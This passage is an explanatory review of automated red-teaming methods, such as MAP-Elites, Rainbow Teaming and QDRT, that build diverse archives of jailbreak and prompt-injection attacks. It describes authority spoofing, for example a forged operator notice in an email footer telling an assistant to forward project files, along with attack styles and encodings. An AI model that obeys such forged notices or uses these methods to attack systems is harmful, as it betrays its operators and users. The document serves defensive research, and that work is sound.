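# Behavior descriptors for archives of prompt-injection and authority-spoofing attacks

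## Prompt injection, attack archives and behavior descriptors

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model act against the instructions of its operator (whoever built the application) or its user. The attack is possible because standing instructions, questions, documents and search results all reach the model as one sequence of text, and any part of that sequence can in principle change what the model does next. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said publicly since late 2025 that developers can contain the problem but not solve it.

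For example, an assistant summarizes new messages in a user's inbox and can send email, but its operator has set a rule that it must never send project details outside the company. In a direct injection, the user types a message meant to make the assistant drop that rule. In an indirect injection, a stranger sends the user an email asking the assistant to forward the latest project files to an outside address. The user asks only for a summary and may never read the email.

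*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a very similar case, except that the same email, with identical wording, can be plain information in one context and a forbidden directive in another, depending on what the operator and the user have asked for. Labeling an attack from its text alone may therefore miss part of what makes it an attack.

Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, but a jailbreak targets the model's safety training to get content it was trained to refuse, while prompt injection targets the instructions of an application or a user. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor, which breaks the application's rules but doesn't involve safety training.

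### The instruction hierarchy and the forged notice

Model developers' main defense against these attacks in training is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), who credit the idea to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues, rank system messages highest, followed by developer, user and tool messages, in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI. In that scheme, the model's provider writes the system message, the operator writes the developer message, and tool messages contain results from a search, a file or an inbox. In many other applications the operator writes the system prompt, so attackers forge "system" and "operator" notices almost interchangeably.

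Guo and colleagues state the rule for conflicts exactly. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th source, counting down from the top. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if this set is not empty} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the email assistant, the operator's rule first excludes every response that sends project details outside. The user's request then narrows the remaining responses to summaries of the inbox. None of these forwards the files as the stranger requested, so the model should ignore the stranger's request.

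Taken literally, the rule means the model ignores a lower-priority instruction only when it conflicts with a higher-priority one. A request in an email to add a link to the summary would therefore pass, because nobody has forbidden it. Damianakis and Psounis set a stricter standard, under which the model follows the operator and the user and treats everything it retrieves as data.

Under either standard an email carries no authority, however official it sounds, because authority comes from the source. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege by how much the system's designer trusts its source. An attacker who controls only an email cannot change its source, but can format a passage to look like a system message or an announcement from the operator, which is called authority spoofing. If the model mistakes the forged message for a genuine one,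 it will rank the attacker's instruction above the user's instructions, even if it applies the hierarchy correctly.

There is some evidence that models do get the source wrong in this way. Chat models receive their input with role tags, which separate the user's text from tool results and other content. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect which of five tags surrounded a passage of ordinary web text. Each passage appeared in all five tags, so the probes could pick up only the tag. The probes showed that writing style and role tags feed into much the same internal features, and that style has the stronger effect when the two disagree. The model represented the injected text internally as the role it imitated. Other cues under the attacker's control had similar effects, including the position of the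 text and explicit statements of who was speaking.

Guo and colleagues tested an attack they call Impersonation, which inserts a fake system message and hands authority to the attacker. Their model resisted it significantly better after training, even though the training did not include this attack.

### Why a defender needs varied attacks

Guo and colleagues trained their defender against an attacker, a language model with no safety guardrails. For each task, the attacker received the higher-ranked instructions and wrote a message meant to make the defender break them. It tested the message on the current defender, received a grade and revised the message, repeating this until it ran out of attempts. They then trained the defender on the final message. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Its robustness against human attackers who adapted to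 the model rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent, so those attackers still succeeded in about one case in eight.

If only success counts, an attacker in such a loop has good reason to reword attacks that already work rather than try new ones. Suppose a forged operator notice sent by email works six times in ten. A reworded copy will probably work about as often, while a first try at something quite different, such as an attack placed on a web page, may work once in ten. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a general pattern in which search algorithms tend to converge early on one or a few good solutions and then stop improving. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, report a steep trade-off between the diversity and the success rate of attacks in earlier automated work on language models.

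This repetition is bad training for the defender. Guo and colleagues worry about shortcuts, such as a model learning to refuse whenever a password appears. Similarly, a defender trained on fake notices that appear only in email footers could earn its reward by ignoring email footers, and the same request in a calendar entry might still get through. An attacker also can't try every possible text. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are about $10^{250}$ possible texts of just 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they expect that small changes to a known attack will rarely produce one that uses a different strategy.

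Guo and colleagues' remedy was to prompt the attacker to explore several strategies. That may well help, but it doesn't record which kinds of attack the attacker tried and which it skipped. Quality-diversity search keeps that record by looking for many solutions, each good of its kind, and storing them in an archive.

### MAP-Elites, step by step

The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, from Mouret and Clune's paper. Their running example is robot design, where an ordinary search returns the fastest robot, while MAP-Elites returns the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. The experimenter chooses these axes and divides each into a few ranges or categories, which creates a grid of cells. A robot's behavior descriptor is its pair of height and weight values, which determines its cell. For attacks, the solution is a text, the quality score can be its attack success rate (the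 share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim), and the axes can be any properties by which someone wants to sort attacks.

The search starts with a batch of random solutions, each placed in its cell. Then it repeats five steps.

1. Choose a parent at random from the filled cells.
2. Change it. For a robot this means a random mutation of its design; for an attack, a language model can rewrite the text.
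3. Score the result.
4. Find its cell by working out its value on every axis.
5. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it beats the occupant, which the search then discards. Otherwise throw the newcomer away.

Attacks compete only with others in the same cell. A weak attack of a new kind therefore survives if its cell is empty, and it can later become the parent of a better attack in the same cell or another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which letting solutions in one cell produce offspring for other cells gave better solutions in each cell than searching every cell separately. One variant of the fifth step, used in *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025), keeps every attack whose score passes a threshold, so one cell can hold many.

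The third step needs a place to run the attacks, such as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated settings (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank). It pairs 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 test cases; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the number of pairs as over 900. Placeholders for injected text appear where outside content naturally would. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment, for instance whether money has moved, because an injection that hijacks the agent could also hijack a language model serving as judge.

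### Coverage and QD-score

Two numbers summarize an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold at least one solution. The QD-score, which Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, use as their main measure, adds up the best quality found in each cell. With $t$ cells, and $Q_i$ for the quality of the best solution in cell $i$ (0 if the cell is empty),

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{filled cells}}{t}, \qquad \text{QD-score} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} Q_i .$$

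Here is a small archive with two delivery channels, three claimed authorities and invented success rates.

| | No claim | User | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Email** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **Web page** | empty | 0.20 | empty |

Four of the six cells hold an attack, so coverage is 4/6, or 0.67. The QD-score is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 1.20, out of a possible 6.

The search first picks the email with the forged operator notice as parent, and the attacker model rewrites it for a web page. The new attack succeeds in 45 percent of attempts and falls in an empty cell, so the search keeps it. Coverage rises to 5/6 and the QD-score to 1.65. A second rewrite stays in the email and operator cell and scores 0.50, so the search discards it because the attack already there scores 0.60. A third rewrite falls in the web page and user cell and scores 0.35, replacing an attack that scored 0.20. Coverage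 stays at 5/6 and the QD-score rises to 1.80.

An attacker with one email that succeeds 95 times in 100 would have a coverage of 1/6 and a QD-score of 0.95. Two attacks at 0.90 each would give a QD-score of 1.80 with a coverage of only 2/6, so the score is a poor measure of variety unless coverage is reported with it. Coverage alone can also mislead. Pugh, Soros and Stanley ran MAP-Elites on a maze with 1,024 cells and a maximum QD-score of 1,024,000. Most runs scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 even though every cell was full, because many cells held poor solutions.

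Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may be empty because the search failed to find a solution or because none exists. Some combinations of attack properties make no sense. For example, text in the user's own message can't pretend to come from the user. A coverage of 0.8 may therefore be the most that a given grid allows.

Papers also define these measures differently. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) defines both as above, while *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines coverage as the number of filled cells and rescales each quality value relative to the lowest and highest before adding them up. If the lowest and highest come from the archive itself, the starting grid above scores 1.60 instead of 1.20, and its weakest attack adds nothing to the total.

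### Five candidate axes

Five properties of prompt-injection attacks are obvious candidates for axes. The table uses all five to classify an email that has a forged notice under the signature and is sent to the assistant from the earlier example.

| Axis | What it records | The forged notice |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery channel | The medium that carries the injected text | Email |
| Placement | Where in that medium the text sits | Footer |
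| Claimed authority | The source the attacker pretends it comes from | Operator |
| Attacker goal | What the attacker wants done | Disclose project files |
| Framing | The reason or situation offered for complying | Routine compliance check |

An attacker can change any one of these without changing the others. The same notice could appear in the subject line, be presented as a message from the user, or ask for a payment. The real delivery channel is still email whatever authority the attacker claims, so delivery channel and claimed authority need separate axes.

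Damianakis and Psounis would not keep all five. They deliberately leave delivery and goal out of their taxonomy and sort attacks only by how the attacker constructs the text, arguing that an attacker can switch topic and channel and still use the same construction. Their scheme does cover the apparent source of the text, the reason to comply and the situation, so it keeps claimed authority and framing. (They use "placement" for the difference between direct and indirect injection, a broader sense than the one in the table.) Leaving out delivery and goal seems right for a catalogue of techniques, but less clearly right for training a defender. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that the position of a text was one of the cues, and a defender may learn to resist a technique in one channel but not in another.

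Using every axis at once may be impractical because of the number of evaluations required. Five axes with five categories each make 3,125 cells. Bendib and colleagues used 200,000 evaluations on a grid of 2,500 cells, or 80 per cell, in simulated robot control. At the same rate, the attack archive would need 250,000 evaluations, each requiring at least one agent run, or several for a meaningful success rate.

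The choice of axes also affects how good the attacks get. Pugh, Soros and Stanley compared two descriptors for robots in mazes, the robot's final position and the direction it mostly faced. Final position is aligned with quality because searching for new positions eventually leads to the exit, while searching for new directions does not. On the two harder mazes, searches that used direction alone were less successful than a plain search for the exit, and searches that included final position were more successful. Using both descriptors together gave some of the best QD-scores. Attacker goal looks like an unaligned axis, since a new goal does not make an attack stronger. Claimed authority could be aligned if some claims reliably work better than others. Testing this requires experiments that vary only the claim.

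All of this assumes that each attack is in the right cell. With a prescribed descriptor, the search picks the cell before the attacker model writes the attack, and nobody checks afterwards that the attack belongs there, as in Samvelyan and colleagues' archives. With a measured descriptor, a rule, a person or a classifier assigns the cell based on the finished attack.

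## Rainbow Teaming and archives whose cells are chosen in advance

Samvelyan and colleagues published Rainbow Teaming in 2024 and describe it as the first quality-diversity search for attacks on language models. They built it to find jailbreaks, in which a user types one message to get a harmful answer. There are no operator rules to break, no email or web page carrying the attack, and no tools to misuse. The archive's axes therefore fit jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, but they matter here because several later archives copied them, along with the practice of choosing the cell before writing the attack.

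### The grid and the loop

The archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. The risk category is the kind of harm in the answer, such as Fraud and Scams, Self-Harm, or Cybercrime and Hacking. The attack styles are Slang, Technical Terms, Role Play, Authority Manipulation, Misspellings, Word Play, Emotional Manipulation, Hypotheticals, Historical Scenario and Uncommon Dialects.

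Samvelyan and colleagues list Authority Manipulation as an attack style without defining it. Dang and colleagues, who reuse the same ten styles, define it as invoking an authority figure or a trusted role, for example by posing as a police officer. A user who claims to be a police officer is still speaking as the user, whereas a forged operator notice imitates a source that the instruction hierarchy ranks above the user. An archive could therefore fill all ten Authority Manipulation cells without containing a forged operator notice.

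The style axis also mixes several properties. Slang and misspellings describe wording, role play and hypotheticals describe framing, and Authority Manipulation describes a claim of authority. A misspelled message in which the user plays a judge fits three of the ten styles, and the grid has no rule for choosing among them.

Each round of the search goes as follows.

1. Draw a parent attack at random from the archive, and separately draw the target cell for its offspring.
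2. Have the attacker model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, rewrite the parent once to fit the target risk category and once more to fit the target style.
3. Discard the rewrite if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. Send the rewrite to the model under attack.
5. Have a judge model compare the response with the one that the target cell's current attack produced. The attack with the more harmful response keeps the cell.

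The judge votes several times, with the order of the two responses swapped, and sees only the responses.

The draw in the first step favors cells whose attacks are still weak. Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *Ruby Teaming*, a successor to the method, write the probability of drawing cell $z$ as

$$p(z) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1 - F_z}{T}\right),$$

where $F_z$ is the quality of the attack in the cell and $T$ is a temperature, which both groups set to 0.1. In Samvelyan and colleagues' archives, $F_z$ is the probability that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, gives to the response being unsafe. At that temperature the search draws a cell with a quality of 0.2 about 1,100 times as often as a cell with a quality of 0.9 ($e^7$). Samvelyan and colleagues' own pseudocode has the sign the other way round, which would favor the strongest cells. It is probably a misprint, since they describe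 the opposite.

### The case for choosing the cell first

Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for choosing each attack's cell before generating the attack. It removes the need to sort finished attacks with a classifier, which "can be inaccurate". It keeps the attacker model from leaving out categories that it tends not to write. It also keeps the search from using rounds on cells that already hold effective attacks.

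Only the worry about classifiers is a reason not to check the label. The attacker model's habits and the wasted rounds are reasons to aim at a particular cell, but a search can do that and still check afterwards whether the attack belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues did not measure how often a classifier would mislabel an attack or how often their attacker model ignored the requested style.

The attacker model's errors may matter more than they seem to, because the judge picks the winner only by how harmful the response is. Suppose, with invented rates, that a cell calls for Authority Manipulation and that one rewrite in ten drops the authority claim and uses a hypothetical scenario that works better. The chance that at least one of 20 rewrites aimed at that cell has the wrong style is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 percent. If the stronger attack always wins, the cell will very likely end up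 holding a hypothetical scenario labeled Authority Manipulation. Samvelyan and colleagues generated far more than 20 rewrites per cell. They ran 2,000 rounds with at least 16 rewrites in each, or about 320 per cell on average, before discarding near copies.

A mediocre classifier would help a good deal. If it caught four in five wrong rewrites, the chance in the example would fall to $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33 percent. Each good rewrite it rejected by mistake would waste one attempt.

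Rainbow Teaming partly checks the risk category. In the final scoring, Llama Guard counts an attack as successful only if the response violates the risk category of the attack's cell, and 95 percent of the attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded by that measure. But this check applies to the response, and an attack that fails it stays in the archive. Rainbow Teaming did not check the attack style at all. A defender who concludes from such an archive that a model is weak against authority claims is assuming that the attacker model actually wrote authority claims.

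### One prompt in many cells

Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories can overlap, so the archive could fill up with nearly identical prompts. To address this, they filter the rewrites for similarity in the third step, which discards about 24 percent of them. The filter uses BLEU, a measure of shared wording from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1. They ran the search with and without the filter against Llama 2-chat 7B. Self-BLEU is BLEU computed between the prompts of one archive, and the compression ratio rises as text gets more repetitive.

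| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Without the filter, the search reuses its most effective prompts in many cells. If both archives are full and each success counts as 1, coverage is the same, but the QD-score is about 99 without the filter and 92 with it. By these two standard metrics, the archive of near copies is better. Both metrics are computed without checking the labels, so neither can detect that two cells hold almost the same attack.

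The filter compares a rewrite only with its parent, so two rewrites of the same parent can still resemble each other. It also compares wording, so a thoroughly reworded prompt can pass while using the same trick. An injection archive would have the same problem wherever two of its axes are correlated, for example if most notices that claim to come from the operator also cite a compliance check.

### Stepping stones, graders and retraining

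Moving attacks between cells seems to help. Samvelyan and colleagues compared the full method with a baseline that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that rewrote each prompt only within its own cell. The full method had a higher success rate than both against Llama 2-chat 7B. They ran a similar comparison on trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, with topic, question word and length as axes. Reusing earlier questions filled 97 percent of the cells, compared with 90 percent when every question was written from scratch, and raised mean quality from 0.79 to 0.91. These results agree with the robot experiments that Mouret and Clune cite, and they suggest that a forged notice that works by email would be a useful starting point for one on a web page.

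After 2,000 rounds, with GPT-4 as the grader, the success rate was about 92 percent against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. On average, an archive kept about half of its success rate against a different model, and only 1 percent of the prompts found against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2-chat 7B. A system prompt that stressed safety cut the search's success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B from 92 to 51 percent. This dependence on the system prompt would be a bigger problem for prompt injection, where every operator writes a different one.

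To check the graders, four of the authors marked the responses to 100 prompts as safe or unsafe. They agreed with each other on 83 percent of the responses, with GPT-4 on 81 percent and with Llama Guard on 78 percent. This agreement is moderate, since they marked about 70 percent of the responses as unsafe and two graders guessing at that rate would agree 58 percent of the time. The check did not measure how well people or models agree on which of ten styles a prompt has, which is likely harder to judge than whether a response is harmful.

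Graders can also disagree widely. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts for the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The benchmark's own classifier counted 8 successful jailbreaks, while Llama Guard counted 66.

The training experiment is the best evidence that such an archive is useful to a defender. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, 1,500 prompts in all, and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of them. On the 300 prompts from the other three, the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92 percent before training to 0.3 percent after it. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. When they reran the whole search against the retrained model, the attack success rate reached 39 percent.

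The 0.3 percent figure comes from an easy test, because the test prompts came from the same search, grid and target as the training prompts. The 39 percent figure is closer to what a defender would face from an attacker who adapts. It also shows that the cells are coarse. The second search used the same grid and labels, and it still found new attacks that worked, even though the model had trained on attacks from every cell. A defender who trains a model on a dozen examples per cell, as here, can't conclude that it now resists those kinds of attack.

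### Memory, and many attacks per cell

All of these results come from 2024 and concern models from 2023 and 2024, most of them small. Later groups got much lower success rates when they ran Rainbow Teaming. Toh and colleagues reached 54 percent against the same Llama 2-chat 7B, which they attribute mainly to their attacker model, Mistral 7B, being a tenth the size of the original one. Dang and colleagues used an attacker model with 3 billion parameters and got between 3 and 64 percent, depending on the target and the starting prompts. If a small attacker model writes weaker attacks, it may also be worse at writing in the requested style, which would make the prescribed label less reliable in the setups that most groups can afford.

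Toh and colleagues' method, Ruby Teaming, keeps the ten styles and uses 11 risk categories, for 110 cells. They add what they call a third dimension, a memory in each cell of the last three successful prompts, each with a short critique by a language model. The attacker model reads this history when it writes the next prompt for that cell. The success rate was 74 percent, against 54 percent for their rerun of Rainbow Teaming. A longer memory didn't help. After 1,000 rounds, the success rate was 65 percent with a memory of three prompts and 49 percent with four.

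Memory gives the search more information about a cell it has already chosen. It doesn't sort attacks into cells, so it isn't a behavior descriptor axis. Ruby Teaming does tighten the check on the risk category a little. The judge decides which response is more harmful in that category, so the category now affects which attack survives. The attack style appears in neither the judge's instructions nor the critic's. Toh and colleagues measured diversity by how evenly successes were spread over the risk categories, which also leaves out style.

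RainbowPlus keeps every prompt whose response has more than a 0.6 probability of being unsafe, according to a small version of Llama Guard. Its runs against Ministral 8B, from six different sets of starting prompts, collected an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Dang and colleagues report that diversity stayed about the same, but they measured it using only the best prompt in each cell because comparing all the prompts would have taken too much computation. The diversity of the full archives, which would matter most to a defender training on them, is therefore unknown.

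The scoring in RainbowPlus is also a step back from Rainbow Teaming. When Samvelyan and colleagues used the Llama Guard probability to decide which attack to keep, the results scored higher with Llama Guard but lower with GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting the grader. Dang and colleagues score attacks with one version of Llama Guard and measure the final success rate with a larger one, so the two may make the same mistakes. The score also measures unsafe content in general, not whether the response fits the cell, so an attack can enter a Self-Harm cell with a response about fraud. RainbowPlus was much weaker on newer commercial models. On HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, it succeeded 29 percent of the time against GPT-4o Mini and 6 percent against GPT-4.1 Nano.

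Dang and colleagues list the hand-written axes as a limitation, as Samvelyan and colleagues did before them. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) keeps risk category and attack style as axes but has language models assign each prompt to a cell. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts by how compatible their texts are. This avoids false labels because prompts have no labels, but it also removes the empty cells that show which kinds of attack nobody has found yet.

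### Attacks built from recipes

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) replaces the attacker model's free rewriting with recipes. Each recipe specifies a main strategy, an optional second strategy, an encoding and a persona, and a program assembles the prompt from templates. An encoding disguises the letters of the request. ROT13, for example, shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. The archive's axes are strategy, encoding and prompt length, with six categories each, for 216 cells.

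The program copies strategy and encoding from the recipe and measures length on the finished prompt. An authority recipe always inserts an authority template, so its label is more reliable than one that depends on an attacker model following instructions. Strategy labels can still mislead because the archive ignores a recipe's second strategy. One of the best attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a multi-turn recipe with role play added, counts only as multi-turn. The program also sends each multi-turn attack as a single message formatted as several turns, rather than as a conversation. Encoding is also both one of the strategies and a separate axis.

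Mitra's authority strategy is closer to authority spoofing than Rainbow Teaming's, because its template forges a system notice that overrides earlier instructions. It is still a jailbreak, because the notice arrives in the user's own message and asks for harmful content. The table gives each strategy's best result against each model.

| Strategy | Devstral-small-2 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
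|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Success | Refusal | Success | Ambiguous |
| Role play | Success | Refusal | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Authority | Success | Ambiguous | Refusal | Ambiguous |
| Hypothetical | Success | Success | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Multi-turn | Success | Success | Success | Ambiguous |
| Encoding | Success | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |

Devstral is a small coding model without dedicated safety training, so only the other three columns reveal much about defenses. Forged system notices didn't succeed against any of those three models. Authority recipes held only 9 percent of the filled cells, compared with 31 percent for hypothetical recipes and 28 percent for multi-turn recipes. Mitra calls authority the least common strategy, although the appendix gives role play 8 percent. Mitra concludes that reframing a request gives a search more to explore than impersonation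 does.

The evidence for that is thin. The first attack that lands in an empty cell fills it, however weak, so the share of filled cells partly reflects which recipes the program tried. The search tested at most 900 prompts per model, about four for each cell, and filled 36 of the 216 cells. The grader only checked for refusal phrases, and when Mitra read 50 responses by hand, about 12 percent of the grades were wrong. Each prompt used a generic placeholder for a harmful request, so a response graded as compliance may have contained nothing dangerous. The three commercial models were already at least a year old when Mitra ran the experiments in January 2026.

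A follow-up, *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026), replaced length with harm category, for 288 cells. The category comes from the HarmBench request that the recipe starts from. Length had been the only label taken from the finished text, so every label now comes from the recipe. Mitra searched for attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models, with three runs for each, and found success rates of 59.4, 45.5, 68.7 and 33.9 percent. Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2, a statistically significant difference.

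This time a language model with 8 billion parameters graded the responses. When Mitra had a 70-billion-parameter model regrade 52 of them, the two agreed on 96 percent of refusals, but their agreement on harm was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The small grader marked every copyright response in that sample as harmful, while the large one marked only half of them. The 100 percent success rate for copyright in all four generations may therefore be due largely to the choice of grader.

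Prompt injection has an advantage here because ordinary code can grade the attacks, as in AgentDojo. The program that runs the test also decides whether the text goes into an email or a web page, so it can guarantee that the attack uses the prescribed delivery channel. Claimed authority and framing depend on the text itself, so their prescribed labels are accurate only if the model that wrote the attack followed them.

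## QDRT and QDAIF, where language models assign the cell

A search can also have a language model read each finished attack, then store the attack in the cell the model names. Samvelyan and colleagues decided against this because they expected a classifier to make mistakes. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF; Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) had already used this approach to evolve opinion pieces, short stories and poems. It explains how a model's answer becomes a position on an axis, and it compares the model's labels with those of human readers. The later QDRT paper applies the same approach to attacks but does not make that comparison.

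### Turning a model's answer into a bin

QDAIF is a version of MAP-Elites in which one language model writes new texts by imitating a few from the archive, and another scores their quality and assigns them to cells. For opinion pieces about eating vegetables, the cells lie along an axis from negative to positive. The judge model is asked whether a piece is positive or negative, and the piece's position depends on how strongly the model favors one answer, measured by the log-probabilities of the two. The quality score is computed the same way, from a yes-or-no question about whether the text is a good one on the requested topic.

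The axis has 20 bins. MAP-Elites normally makes bins equally wide, but Bradley and colleagues found that equal steps in the model's output did not match equal changes in the text. They attributed this to calibration, since the probabilities these models give a label don't rise evenly with how well the label fits. So they made the bins narrower toward both ends of the range, and after reading the texts, they judged the new bins closer to what people perceive.

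Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge gives a lukewarm endorsement of vegetables a 0.96 probability of being positive and an enthusiastic one 0.999, while texts scored between 0.4 and 0.6 all read as mixed. Twenty equal bins would put the two endorsements in the same bin and spread the mixed texts over four. The right bin widths depend on the judge, so the bins may need to be reset for a new model.

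For poems, QDAIF used categories instead of a scale. GPT-4 chose the closest of five genres and the closest of five tones, which gives 25 cells. Claimed authority would also need categories, since "operator" and "user" are not points on a scale. But a judge that has to name the closest category will label every text, including texts that fit none of the categories.

GPT-4 also wrote the poems. When it was told only to use a different genre and tone from the parent's, some cells stayed empty, including those for limericks. Bradley and colleagues then added a randomly chosen target genre and tone to the instructions, while GPT-4 still judged the finished poem. Combining a prescribed target with a measured label in this way would suit an attack search that has trouble reaching some cells.

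### How far human readers agreed

Six annotators, who were co-authors and colleagues, labeled texts from 28 experiments without knowing which method had produced them. Two annotators read each text and chose one of three labels, such as positive, negative or neutral. Bradley and colleagues grouped the 20 bins into the same three labels for comparison.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 73% |
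| Model with an annotator | 73% |
| Model with both annotators, where they agreed | 82% |
| The same, without texts that both called neutral | 95% |

The model agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other, and most disagreements were in the middle of the axis. That is a good result for a judge, but the sample included texts from both ends of each axis, which are the easiest to label. A check with three labels also can't show whether neighboring bins differ in a way a reader would notice, so it supports an archive with three bins better than one with 20.

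The labels also depended on the judge's prompt. With no examples in the prompt, the judge agreed with readers on the genre of 80 percent of stories. With two, four and eight examples, agreement fell to 50, 67 and 57 percent, respectively. These samples are small, but anyone who changes a judge's prompt should probably check its labels again.

The language model's quality scores rose with human ratings over most of the range, but the relationship disappeared between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that the judge scored highly but people didn't like. The problem was worse when they replaced the judge with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar they are. The best-scoring opinion pieces were very similar to the search's description of the desired text, and readers rated them lower than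 QDAIF's in all four versions of the search. A search pushes every cell toward the top of the quality scale, which is where QDAIF's scores were least reliable.

### QDRT: 154 cells and two judges

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, by Wang, Xue and colleagues, applies measured labels to jailbreaks. The 2026 version describes QDRT, a method that trains language models to write attacks instead of evolving a set of prompts. It uses Llama Guard 3's 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, which together make 154 cells. The styles are Rainbow Teaming's ten plus Straightforward Request, for plainly worded requests.

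The extra style is useful because it gives a cell to prompts that have lost their intended style. With only the original ten styles, a judge would have to label a plain request as something like slang or role play. Authority Manipulation is still defined as a user pretending to be an authority figure, so a forged operator notice has no cell here either.

Llama Guard 3 takes the attack and the response as input. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" is the toxicity score, and it also gives a probability for each risk category. Wang and colleagues had no specialized classifier for styles, so they asked general models to pick one of the 11. The smaller experiments used Llama-3.2-3B with only a list of style names, and the larger ones used GPT-4.1 with a one-sentence definition of each style. Both prompts include two solved examples. One is a request for the model to act as the user's dead grandmother,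 which the prompt labels Role Play. Emotional Manipulation would fit equally well, but the judge can name only one style.

In training, the program draws a category $c$ and a style $s$ and tells the attacker model to write a prompt $x$ for that cell. The model under attack produces a response $y$. The reward is

$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\, p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; t(x,y) \,\right],$$

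where $p(c \mid x,y)$ is the probability of the requested category, $p(s \mid x)$ the probability of the requested style, $t(x,y)$ the toxicity score, and $\mathbb{E}_y$ an average over possible responses.

Say the program requests Non-Violent Crimes and Authority Manipulation. Llama Guard 3 scores the category at 0.8 and the response's toxicity at 0.9, but the style judge scores Authority Manipulation at only 0.5 because the claim of authority is vague. The reward is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the attacker model makes the claim explicit, the style probability might rise to 0.9 while toxicity falls to 0.8, giving a reward of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.58. The second prompt gets a higher reward although its response is less harmful, whereas the first would have kept the cell under Rainbow Teaming's rule.

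For prompt injection, the category factor could become the attacker's goal, and the toxicity score could become a check of whether the attack worked. The style factor could become the probability that the text claims the requested authority. The delivery channel wouldn't need a judge.

### Several attacks per cell

QDRT trains four attacker models, all built on the small model GPT-2. Each covers some of the styles, and every 400 steps the program reassigns the styles according to what each model writes most often. The training method, GFlowNets, teaches a model to produce prompts in proportion to their reward, so it should keep writing several kinds of good prompt. About half the training steps use new prompts and half use stored ones.

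The buffer of stored prompts is organized like an archive, except that each cell can hold several prompts. The program assigns each new prompt to the cell for its most probable category and style, and adds it if there is room. Otherwise, the new prompt replaces the one with the lowest toxicity score in that cell, provided its own score is higher. The buffer holds 5,000 prompts, or about 32 per cell if they were evenly spread.

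The buffer does not account for how sure the judge was. With 11 styles, the most probable one can have a probability of just over 9 percent. A prompt that the judge considers 35 percent likely to be Authority Manipulation, with every other style lower, enters that cell on the same terms as a prompt at 95 percent, and it stays longer if its response is more toxic. The reward does depend on the probability, so the attacker model still has less to gain from the vague prompt. But anyone reading the archive to find a model's weaknesses sees both prompts as equally good examples of the style.

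### The reported gains

Wang and colleagues attacked three models and used GPT-4.1 as the style judge. They compared QDRT with Rainbow Teaming, Ruby Teaming, plain GFlowNets, and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that rewards toxicity but not variety. The table gives mean QD-scores out of a possible 154, with coverage in brackets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
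|---|---|---|---|
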